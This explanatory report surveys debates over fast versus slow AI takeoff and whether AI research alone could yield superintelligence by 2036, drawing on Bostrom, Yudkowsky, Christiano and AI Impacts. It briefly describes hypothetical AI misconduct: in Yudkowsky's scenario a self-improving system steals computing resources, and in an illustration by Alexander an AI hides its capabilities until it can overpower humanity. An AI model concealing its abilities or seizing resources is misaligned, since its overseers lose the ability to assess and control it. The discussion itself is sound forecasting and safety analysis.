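# Fast or slow takeoff, and whether AI research alone will produce the first superintelligence within a decade

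## What superintelligence, takeoff and "AI research alone" mean

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. None exists yet. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build one, how soon, and how quickly it would follow the first machines of roughly human ability. They also disagree about whether AI research alone could produce one, without more radical technologies such as genetically enhanced scientists or computer copies of human brains. Several of the largest AI companies now aim to build human-level AI within about ten years, so the question has become whether AI research alone could produce the first superintelligence by the end of 2036.

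The idea in its modern form goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion".

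The first step follows from the definition, but the later steps also depend on how much each machine improves on the one before and how long each round takes, which Good's argument does not specify. If the gains shrink while the rounds lengthen, the chain can continue for a long time without an explosion. Much of the present dispute is about those two quantities.

### Superintelligence and AGI

Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. He deliberately left open what such an intellect would be made of.

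The requirement of breadth rules out the many programs that already beat everyone at something. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, excludes both by name ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

Mathematics is a harder case because the recent results there are striking. Genewein and colleagues' examples of what current systems have done include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, in a form that software can check. Even if all of these survive scrutiny, they are evidence about only one field, where machines can often check answers.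 Genewein and colleagues also report that today's models have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Some writers require the level of a skilled professional. Genewein and colleagues require only that of the median person, but they expect the first AGI to be well above human level on many tasks from the start, since current models already are.

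Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *From AGI to ASI* requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system should also need perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist, but not a whole research field, would meet Bostrom's definition and fail this one.

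Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, so forecasts of its length are hard to compare when writers define those two levels differently. A writer who measures from AI that matches the median person to AI that matches a whole research field of experts will find a longer takeoff than one who measures from the level of a top professional to just past the best living scientist, even if both are describing the same history.

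### When, how fast and by which route

This debate often mixes three questions. The first is when human-level AI will arrive, and an answer to it is called a timeline. The second is how long the takeoff will last. The third is whether superintelligence will come from AI research, from changes to human brains, or from copies of them.

Bostrom kept the first two apart in a short essay that shares its title with his better-known book of 2014. It might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries to reach human-level AI, wrote Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, and nobody was in a position to know which. Yet he thought the step from there to superintelligence "likely to be much quicker". In one scenario it would take weeks or hours; he also allowed for a more gradual transition with many parties involved. (The essay shows how the questions separate. It is a poor guide to what he would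 forecast today.)

A fast takeoff can follow a long timeline. For example, AI research could stall in the 2030s, so that human-level AI arrives only in 2070. If the new system is very good at redesigning itself, it could far exceed every human expert four months later.

The other history has a short timeline but a slow takeoff. Human-level AI arrives in 2028, but each further gain requires more chips, power stations and laboratory work than the last. Firms adopt the systems and whole industries change before superintelligence appears in 2050.

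Superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2036 in either history, although one has a fast takeoff and the other an early AGI. Whether it meets the deadline depends on the time until human-level AI plus the length of the takeoff. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and takeoff lasted six years, which is slow as the term is commonly used in this debate, superintelligence would arrive in 2035. A person can therefore expect both a slow takeoff and superintelligence within the decade.

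The word "fast" causes trouble of its own, because writers use it in two senses. It can mean short in calendar time. It can also mean discontinuous, that is, with a jump in capability far above the previous trend. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), in its textbook chapter *Takeoff*, warns that people often swap the two terms, and suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise. All four combinations are possible:

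| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Capability doubles in a year, then in a month, then in a week, along a curve that an observer could have drawn in advance | Progress accelerates, and sudden jumps come on top |
| **Slow** | Capability grows by a steady percentage for many years | Long ordinary stretches, with an unexpected breakthrough now and then |

*Takeoff* gives the explosive power of weapons as an example of a discontinuity outside AI. Explosive power jumped with the first nuclear bomb, while computer processing power has grown much more smoothly. Such jumps have been rare in the history of technology, and some researchers take that as evidence for a continuous takeoff. But a continuous takeoff could still be very fast, so the rarity of past jumps does little to show that a takeoff would last for years.

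Bostrom's book classifies takeoffs by calendar time alone. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he could not exclude a slow one.

Many later writers call a takeoff fast if it takes up to about a year and slow if it takes several years, and this report uses the words the same way. A three-month takeoff is therefore fast here and a five-year takeoff is slow, though Bostrom would call both moderate. Even a slow takeoff could be rapid by historical standards. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom *Takeoff* cites, compares it to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

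"AI research alone" means reaching superintelligence without depending on enhanced humans or emulated brains. Human researchers may take part from beginning to end. The description would not apply if the decisive advance came from scientists whose intelligence had been raised by embryo selection or a brain implant, or from minds that ran as software copied from scanned brains.

The line between AI research and whole brain emulation is partly a convention. Bostrom placed approaches to machine intelligence on a single spectrum, with whole brain emulation at one end and wholly unnatural designs at the other. Even with emulation excluded, AI research can still borrow plenty of ideas from neuroscience. "Alone" also doesn't rule out building more and better chips, so the claim that AI research alone will produce superintelligence is weaker than the claim of a software intelligence explosion, in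 which the stock of chips stays fixed.

### How a model is made, and where compute enters

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the network processes mostly human-written text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the parameters so that the errors would have been slightly smaller. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns much of what people have written down.

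Post-training makes the predictor useful. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever tendencies led to a high score. These later stages used to need little computing. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computing they use.

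After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the finished model is called inference. Extra computing helps here too, because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several attempts and choose among them. With current models, though, the benefit levels off fairly soon.

(Good had expected that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and his paper builds on a theory of how groups of brain cells hold meaning and memory. The recipe just described needs much less of that than he supposed.)

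Compute, meaning computing hardware and its use, goes into training, inference and experiments. Outsiders tend to overlook the experiments, but to find out whether a new training method works, AI researchers usually have to train models with it and compare the results. All three uses compete for chips, so a company that runs more copies of a model for its customers has fewer chips left for trying out the next one.

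A loop of machines improving machines would also depend on the physical world, because it requires experiments. Digital researchers might think many times faster than humans, but as Genewein and colleagues point out, they would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

A count of chips understates the growth in computing for AI, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Researchers combine hardware and algorithmic efficiency in a measure called effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* estimates its growth by multiplying three yearly factors from the past decade: about 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

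The authors stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound. Spending growth looks the least sustainable of the three, since no industry can multiply its investment by 2.5 every year for long. Without it, they estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. This estimate covers only abilities that AI already has, and does not address whether more compute will bring new ones, or how many.

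### Four routes inside AI research

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI research might lead from AGI to superintelligence, none of which requires an enhanced human or an emulated brain.

The simplest of the four routes is to keep scaling with larger models, more data and more compute. Scaling drove the progress of the past decade, and it is the only route with a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to. The main uncertainties are how much capability each further increase will add and how long the world can supply the money, chips, energy and data.

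A change of paradigm would replace part of the current approach to AI, for instance with a new kind of network, a new training method, or hardware that works more like nerve cells. Such a change might greatly reduce the data or energy needed for learning. It is almost impossible to predict, and the authors expect researchers to look for one in earnest mainly if improvements to the current approach run out.

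Superintelligence could also arise from a group of AI systems. Once one AGI exists, its owners can copy it, and a million copies that divide up the work and share what they learn might achieve what no single copy could, much as a research institute can do more than any of its members. Bostrom's book calls this collective superintelligence. It also describes "speed superintelligence", which *Superintelligence 5* summarizes as doing what a human does, only faster. Nobody yet knows which kinds of problem a larger group of AI systems would solve much better than a small one.

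The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which can then help more. AI can contribute better code, chip designs or training data. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman play at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. A group of AI systems might also save resources by specialising and use what they save to grow further. Weak versions of this loop already exist, since AI helps write research code, and the authors think a stronger one could either take off or stall early.

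The four can proceed side by side, and progress on one may speed up another. The list describes possibilities without assigning them probabilities. It assumes that somebody has already built an AGI, and the paper says only that continued acceleration over the next years cannot be ruled out.

The main positions differ over how much these routes can deliver and how soon, and some are compatible with one another. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think that a system could go from near human level to far beyond it in anywhere from hours to about a year. Those who expect a gradual one think that AI will transform the economy over several years before any superintelligence exists. Proponents of a software intelligence explosion argue that automated research on algorithms, data and code could dramatically accelerate progress even without additional chips. Sceptics doubt that AI research will produce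 superintelligence by the end of 2036, because they think that present methods lack something essential or that the necessary inputs will become available too slowly. Some writers hold that improved human brains, or faithful copies of them, may lead to superintelligence before AI research alone does.

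## The case for a sudden takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a sudden takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He set out his reasoning in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If an AI system uses each gain in intelligence to improve itself again, the speed of takeoff depends on how much more intelligence it gains each time. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and thinks it is probably large.

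In the scenario Yudkowsky regards as typical, a company, university, hedge fund or government develops an AI system until it begins a series of self-improvements that does not level off. The system improves its own algorithms and buys, rents or steals existing computers, so it never has to wait for a new chip factory. Eventually it can solve problems such as designing proteins that assemble molecular machines, and from then on it can build its own hardware. Yudkowsky wrote that the climb to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

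He gave no date for an intelligence explosion, and thought people probably cannot know when one will happen. But if he is right about the takeoff, superintelligence by the end of 2036 requires little more than some system reaching the critical level before then.

Speed matters so much to Yudkowsky because a sudden takeoff leaves no time to correct mistakes. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

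In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive, though he admits that nothing in history has changed the world as quickly as a fast takeoff would.

### From chimpanzee to human

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only about seven million years of evolution separate the two. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in the design of a mind can have vast effects.

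Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to estimate how much natural selection gains in intelligence required. If each gain had required ten times as much as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but he sees no sign that it did.

The brain's energy use also supports the case for a sudden takeoff. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation makes brains more efficient, a species can keep the same abilities with a smaller brain, or it can spend even more energy on thinking. If extra thinking had brought hominids little benefit, their brains should have shrunk, but they grew instead.

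The researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, replies that evolution was not optimizing for this kind of intelligence. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or toolmaking, so natural selection could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales rise sharply once it does. AI companies are unlikely to overlook such easy improvements, because they look for anything that makes their products more useful.

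Yudkowsky accepts that AI development may follow a different curve for this reason. But he points out that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains shaped by making handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for it, so designs that general must exist. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not count as strong evidence.

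The gap between the species may also reflect a one-time gain from language, which lets knowledge build up across generations. Yudkowsky discusses this possibility at length and thinks humans may still be far from sharing knowledge as well as machines could. But today's language models start from what people have written down, so they may have made much of this gain before reaching human level.

The fossil record is decent evidence that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder on the way to the human level, but much weaker evidence that AI will cross a comparable gap suddenly.

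### Thresholds and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how a small change can turn a fading process into a growing one. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The pile's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1.

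Suppose a pile starts with one unit of neutrons and goes through a thousand rounds of splitting. If *k* is 0.99, less than a ten-thousandth of a unit remains, but if *k* is 1.01, there are about 21,000 units, even though the bricks look much the same in both piles.

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons emerged after a delay and the pile needed them to keep *k* above 1. Yudkowsky notes that the output would have doubled every tenth of a second if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*. The speed of such a process therefore depends on both *k* and the generation time, which is the time one round takes.

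(He says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy and that an AI need not behave like uranium.)

For AI, a *k* below 1 would mean that self-improvement dies out. A value slightly above 1 would produce growth like the world economy's, perhaps faster. An explosion would require a *k* well above 1 and short rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to start growing rapidly, and thinks few systems will spend long in between.

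Christiano doubts that progress would suddenly speed up once AI can sustain its own improvement, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. A system just past that threshold could improve slowly for years if each round took months. Human researchers also keep advancing AI before it reaches the threshold, so the growth above it would not follow a period of little progress. Since a threshold alone does not make a takeoff sudden, Yudkowsky also needs a reason to expect large gains and short rounds. His reason is that a machine can change its own design.

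### A mind that improves its own design

Farming, science and computers all helped people invent more, but none let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

Machines also have a lot of room to improve on the brain. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion steps in the same time. Programmers can copy software exactly and change one part of it to see what happens, which is far harder with a living brain.

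Yudkowsky imagines a series of improvements in intelligence like those of hominid evolution, but made by the mind itself rather than driven by outside pressure. As the mind gets smarter, it works faster and better, so it reaches the next improvement sooner. It would slow down only if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than its ability to find them.

Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each further gain in performance. Yudkowsky himself raises this as an objection to a sudden takeoff. If results grew only with the logarithm of the effort, a million researchers would achieve just twice as much as a thousand. He answers that the evolution of the human brain did not show such diminishing returns, but AI research might not follow the same curve as evolution.

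*Superintelligence 6* mentions an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to hold up even very fast thinkers. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system would choose improvements that don't involve waiting. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, grows more than 6,000-fold, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. He grants that changes to the code will eventually reach a ceiling. For a sudden takeoff, that ceiling has to be high enough for the system to overcome its dependence on existing hardware.

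### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom puts the question into a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement requires. Bostrom calls the relation qualitative because there is no agreed way to measure any of the three quantities.

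The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. The system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover when it supplies more of this effort than everyone else combined. From then on, most of the effort grows as the system becomes more capable.

In a hypothetical case where recalcitrance stays constant, a human team supplies 100 units of effort throughout. The system starts with a capability of 10 and spends all its capability on improving itself, which initially adds 10 units of effort. Each unit of effort, sustained for a year, raises capability by one. After *t* years, the capability is 110*e*^*t* − 100.

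| Years | Capability if only the team works | Capability if the system helps | System's share of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 110 | 199 | 67% |
| 2 | 210 | 713 | 88% |
| 3 | 310 | 2,109 | 95% |
| 4 | 410 | 5,906 | 98% |

The crossover comes after about seven months. By the fourth year the system is more than fourteen times as capable as it would have been with human effort alone, even though it has become no easier to improve.

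This growth is exponential, but whether it is fast depends on the assumed recalcitrance. The same growth would take twenty years if recalcitrance were five times as high, and about two weeks if it were a hundredth of the assumed value.

Bostrom also works through a steeper case in which recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. He offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. One reason he gives for why recalcitrance might fall is that a single missing insight may be holding back an otherwise ready system. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objects that this seldom happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any technology.

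The crossover may also be far away, because a product can be very useful and still contribute little to its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google, whose staff might spend only about 0.5% of their working time on searches. Making the search engine 10% faster would then save them about 0.05% of their time. AI is a better candidate for this kind of feedback than a search engine because it can do research, but the relation does not determine when AI will do most of that research.

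### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run many copies of the first human-level software, or to run it at great speed, when somebody writes it. The number of human-level minds could then jump from one to thousands or millions without anyone building another chip. Bostrom estimates that if the program runs on a personal computer, its owner could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars.

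Bostrom describes a similar overhang of content. He imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Within a few weeks, it would have read the whole Library of Congress and would know far more than any human.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asks why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same question applies to hardware, since developers should already have bought more computing if it is cheap and makes their system better. A hardware overhang shrinks when firms buy all the chips they can, because few idle machines are left for the first capable system to take over.

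Pretraining has largely used up the content overhang, but part of the hardware overhang remains. The chips that train a large model can run many copies of it once training ends, so many copies of the first human-level system would probably be running soon after it was trained. This would suddenly increase the number of workers, but it would suddenly increase intelligence only if many copies could solve problems that one cannot, or could quickly design something better than themselves.

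Yudkowsky's argument depends less on hardware than Bostrom's. He expects better algorithms to matter more, though he allows that somebody might push a promising system past the threshold by running it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

### Little warning from the economy

Yudkowsky does not count on AI transforming the economy before it becomes dangerous, because new products reach the market slowly even when the technology is ready. For example, AI may be able to drive cars well for years before governments allow it on every road. He has suggested, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

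An AI might also hide what it can do. In Alexander's illustration, a system with an IQ of 200 wants to overpower humanity and expects to need an IQ of 800. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Observers would see disappointing progress followed by a catastrophe.

Even steady progress can look sudden. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts near zero and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor research paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes the world, even though each takes one year and the rate of improvement is the same.

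This argument is stronger for physical industries than for software. A company does not usually need a regulator's approval to let AI write programs or run experiments in its own laboratory, and those uses matter most for a feedback loop. The precursors have also been visible. In September 2025, AI Frontiers described systems that already drafted legal briefs and solved advanced mathematical problems. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not conclusively settle several questions, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

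Yudkowsky's argument shows that economic statistics are an unreliable warning of takeoff. But weak economic growth from AI today is not evidence of a sudden takeoff, since it would also be normal early in a slow one.

### What large training runs change

When Bostrom wrote his book, he could not rule out that a lone programmer would build the decisive system. Since then, the most capable systems have come from large training runs on many expensive chips. Bostrom had argued that a slow takeoff would be harder to exclude if the first human-level machine needed costly supercomputers, because its owners could not cheaply add much more hardware.

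Today's models also do not improve by rewriting a compact program. No one can edit their parameters the way a programmer edits code, and a much better model has usually meant more training. This removes most of the support for a takeoff in hours or days, at least with present methods.

The argument for a feedback loop still applies to today's models. Bostrom counts designing a successor as self-improvement, and these models already help design theirs. Yudkowsky's list of ways an intelligence explosion might start includes someone applying unprecedented computing power to algorithms that scale. His claim that human intelligence is not an upper limit also does not depend on how machines learn.

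The rounds of improvement have become longer. Suppose a sudden takeoff means a thousandfold gain in capability within a year. If a round takes one day, each has to increase capability by only about 2%, but if it takes three months, each of the year's four rounds has to multiply capability by 5.6. A sudden takeoff therefore requires either enormous gains from every training run or a discovery that lets a system improve greatly without another run.

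## The case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano thinks weaker AI systems will probably change the economy before anyone builds one able to transform the world. He made this case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which takes up some of Robin Hanson's arguments from the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and adds new ones.

### A test in world output

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of goods and services produced, doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it also doubles.

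Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is just under 3% growth a year. Christiano therefore expects several years of growth at more than six times today's rate before the economy starts doubling annually. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he guesses that AI that produces 50% growth will come years, rather than months or decades, before AI that produces 100% growth.

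Two invented histories show what the test allows:

| Year | Growth in history A | Growth in history B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth over years 2–5 | 123% | 52% |

History A is a slow takeoff and history B is a fast one, but even in A, growth rises from an ordinary rate to 100% in five years. A post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people should drop the word "slow" because readers will take it to mean that powerful AI is further away.

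Although Christiano argues for a slow takeoff, he gave a 30% chance of a fast one, by his own test, in an online discussion. He gave a 10–20% chance of a takeoff as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky describes.

Christiano had meant the test to mark a speed-up without historical precedent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, checked that claim against estimates of past world output. It found two occasions, around the agricultural revolution, when output doubled over some interval without first doubling over an interval four times as long. The data for that period are poor because they are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person stayed about the same. Christiano distrusts the figures but conceded that his claim about precedent was probably wrong.

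Under this test, if output first doubles within a single year in 2036, a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling that starts no later than 2032. Anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and a one-year doubling in 2036 therefore has to expect growth of around 19% a year to begin within about five years.

### Why weaker systems should come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, somebody can probably build a slightly worse one that would still be very valuable. Suppose a company raises money to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much money might have trained a system that could transform the economy, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Many people are already competing to build and sell such systems, so Christiano expects someone to build the earlier one.

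This is why he says a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 either way, the economy is already growing very quickly in the early 2030s under a slow takeoff, while under a fast one it still looks fairly normal. Yudkowsky considers the comparison misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, which puts the large effects further from today as well.

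Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI research. He expects AI to overtake human researchers while it is improving at a pace people can follow, perhaps doubling in usefulness in a year. Progress could then speed up a great deal. In one of his illustrations, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three. If it kept halving, any number of doublings would fit into two years, though physical limits would eventually stop this.

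Alexander finds partial automation more plausible than a sudden switch from no help to full automation. He suspects that in some laboratories, interns do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for certain problems. If so, some levels of ability must be enough for two-thirds of AI research but not for all of it.

AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier Go programs, which seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress. Christiano attributes the jump to the small size of the field. Individual programmers had set the previous standard, so DeepMind could gain a lot by devoting a large team and more money to the problem. Such jumps should become rarer as more people compete to find the easy improvements.

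But how crowded a field looks depends on how broadly one defines it. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were working on flight, including balloons and airships, but few were working on aeroplanes. After a sudden takeoff, someone could always say that many people had worked on AI but few on the decisive technique. Christiano replies that new techniques usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in a valuable field investors notice them well before they overtake the old ones. He grants that a secret project can look like a jump to outsiders who never saw its earlier versions.

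He says he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed course. Gains that had been available for some time would then arrive all at once.

### Trade between firms and automation across the economy

Hanson's version of gradualism relies less on the properties of AI and more on a comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Mechanical gears helped make the steam engine possible, and the steam engine made railways possible, but industrialization didn't happen at any single moment.

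On this view, an AI project is one firm among many and depends on other firms for chips, software, data and ideas. A firm with a useful partial innovation usually gains more by trading with others than by working alone, so improvements spread and the whole economy speeds up together. A project that kept its innovations to itself would outgrow everyone else only if it invented more than the rest of the world could offer it.

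Hanson also expected the first human-like AI to be uploaded human brains. Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But the argument about trade doesn't depend on uploading. Its weak point is that a company whose system can do most kinds of work could run many copies of it, and might need fewer trading partners than any earlier firm.

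Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a similar case for the research group Epoch AI in *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025). They expect AI to add more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by doing research, because research and development account for only part of economic growth. Output also rises when workers have more equipment, firms organise themselves better and people learn on the job. Erdil and Barnett also think that AI would need a wide range of skills to replace researchers fully, and that AI with those skills could take over much other work.

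This supports a gradual takeoff if broad automation comes before or alongside the automation of AI research. But their claim about value doesn't establish that order. AI companies employ a tiny fraction of the world's workers, so one of them could automate its own research with hardly any direct effect on world output. The later argument, about the skills research requires, matters more here. It would fail if AI research turned out to be unusually easy to automate, for example because so much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers.

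### The 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of online conversations in September 2021. Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become useful in one industry after another. He expected investment in AI and its hardware to reach trillions of dollars, partly in the hope of future profits. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in at least one year before any catastrophe.

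Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because regulation would keep weaker systems from changing much. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time when approval takes far longer. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and he doubted that every country would block this.

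Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a system with nearly all of a later system's technology should have a comparable effect. He said no earlier cryptocurrency had both 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expects that people looking back on any takeoff will find smooth trends, but not necessarily in anything they cared about beforehand.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. They discussed Codex, then OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano suggested that its revenue might start at under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. A bet on economic growth of 10% in a year seemed more promising, but Yudkowsky's view did not rule out such growth, and he could not collect his winnings if the world ended. Until that point, both views predict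 much the same things.

Three months later they did agree on a bet about how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky considered an early win slightly more likely than his opponent did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad, but this does little to settle their disagreement, since fast but steady progress could produce the same result.

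Other remarks from the exchange are easier to judge now. Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue before a takeoff would go against his model. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, which is closer to what Christiano described. But Christiano also expected competitors to erode the lead of the chip designer Nvidia, and by 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. Evidently one firm can keep a large advantage for years, even in a crowded and very profitable field.

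Economic growth might also give little warning, regardless of regulation, because the part of the economy driven by AI could start out very small. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth, although the AI part's growth rate never changes.

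Christiano's reply would be that AI also makes the rest of the economy more productive, so its effects should appear earlier. The post gives Amdahl's law as a reason to doubt this. This rule from computing says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. If AI does half of a job instantly, the job still takes half as long as before. The post accepts that a slow takeoff would be likely if this objection is wrong.

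### Jumps in the history of technology

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. They chose technologies that seemed likely to have made one and compared each advance in performance with the earlier trend, measuring its size by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. They classed an advance of 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large one.

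Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends and found ten events that clearly broke from a trend and were worth more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons and the steamship *Great Eastern*. The study's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, gives the fuller counts:

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
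| Case studies | 21 |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a moderate or large discontinuity | 20 |
| Trends with a large discontinuity | 15 |
| Moderate and large discontinuities in total | 88 |
| Large discontinuities | 39 |
| Events behind all 88 | 63 |
| Events with a large discontinuity that clearly broke from the trend | 10 |

About two in five of these trends contain a large discontinuity, but the researchers picked cases where they hoped to find one, so the share among all technologies must be much lower. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that jumps of more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate are rare on measures people care about. It also finds the arguments that AGI will be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

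This is good evidence against assuming a discontinuity by default. It is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because the study measures each jump against the technology's own past. Ten years of progress is a modest gain in a field that improves by 1% a year, but at the recent growth rate of effective compute it would be a factor of ten billion, and AI could change the world without a jump that large.

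### How smooth recent progress has been

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score, so researchers can compare models from different years even if they took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

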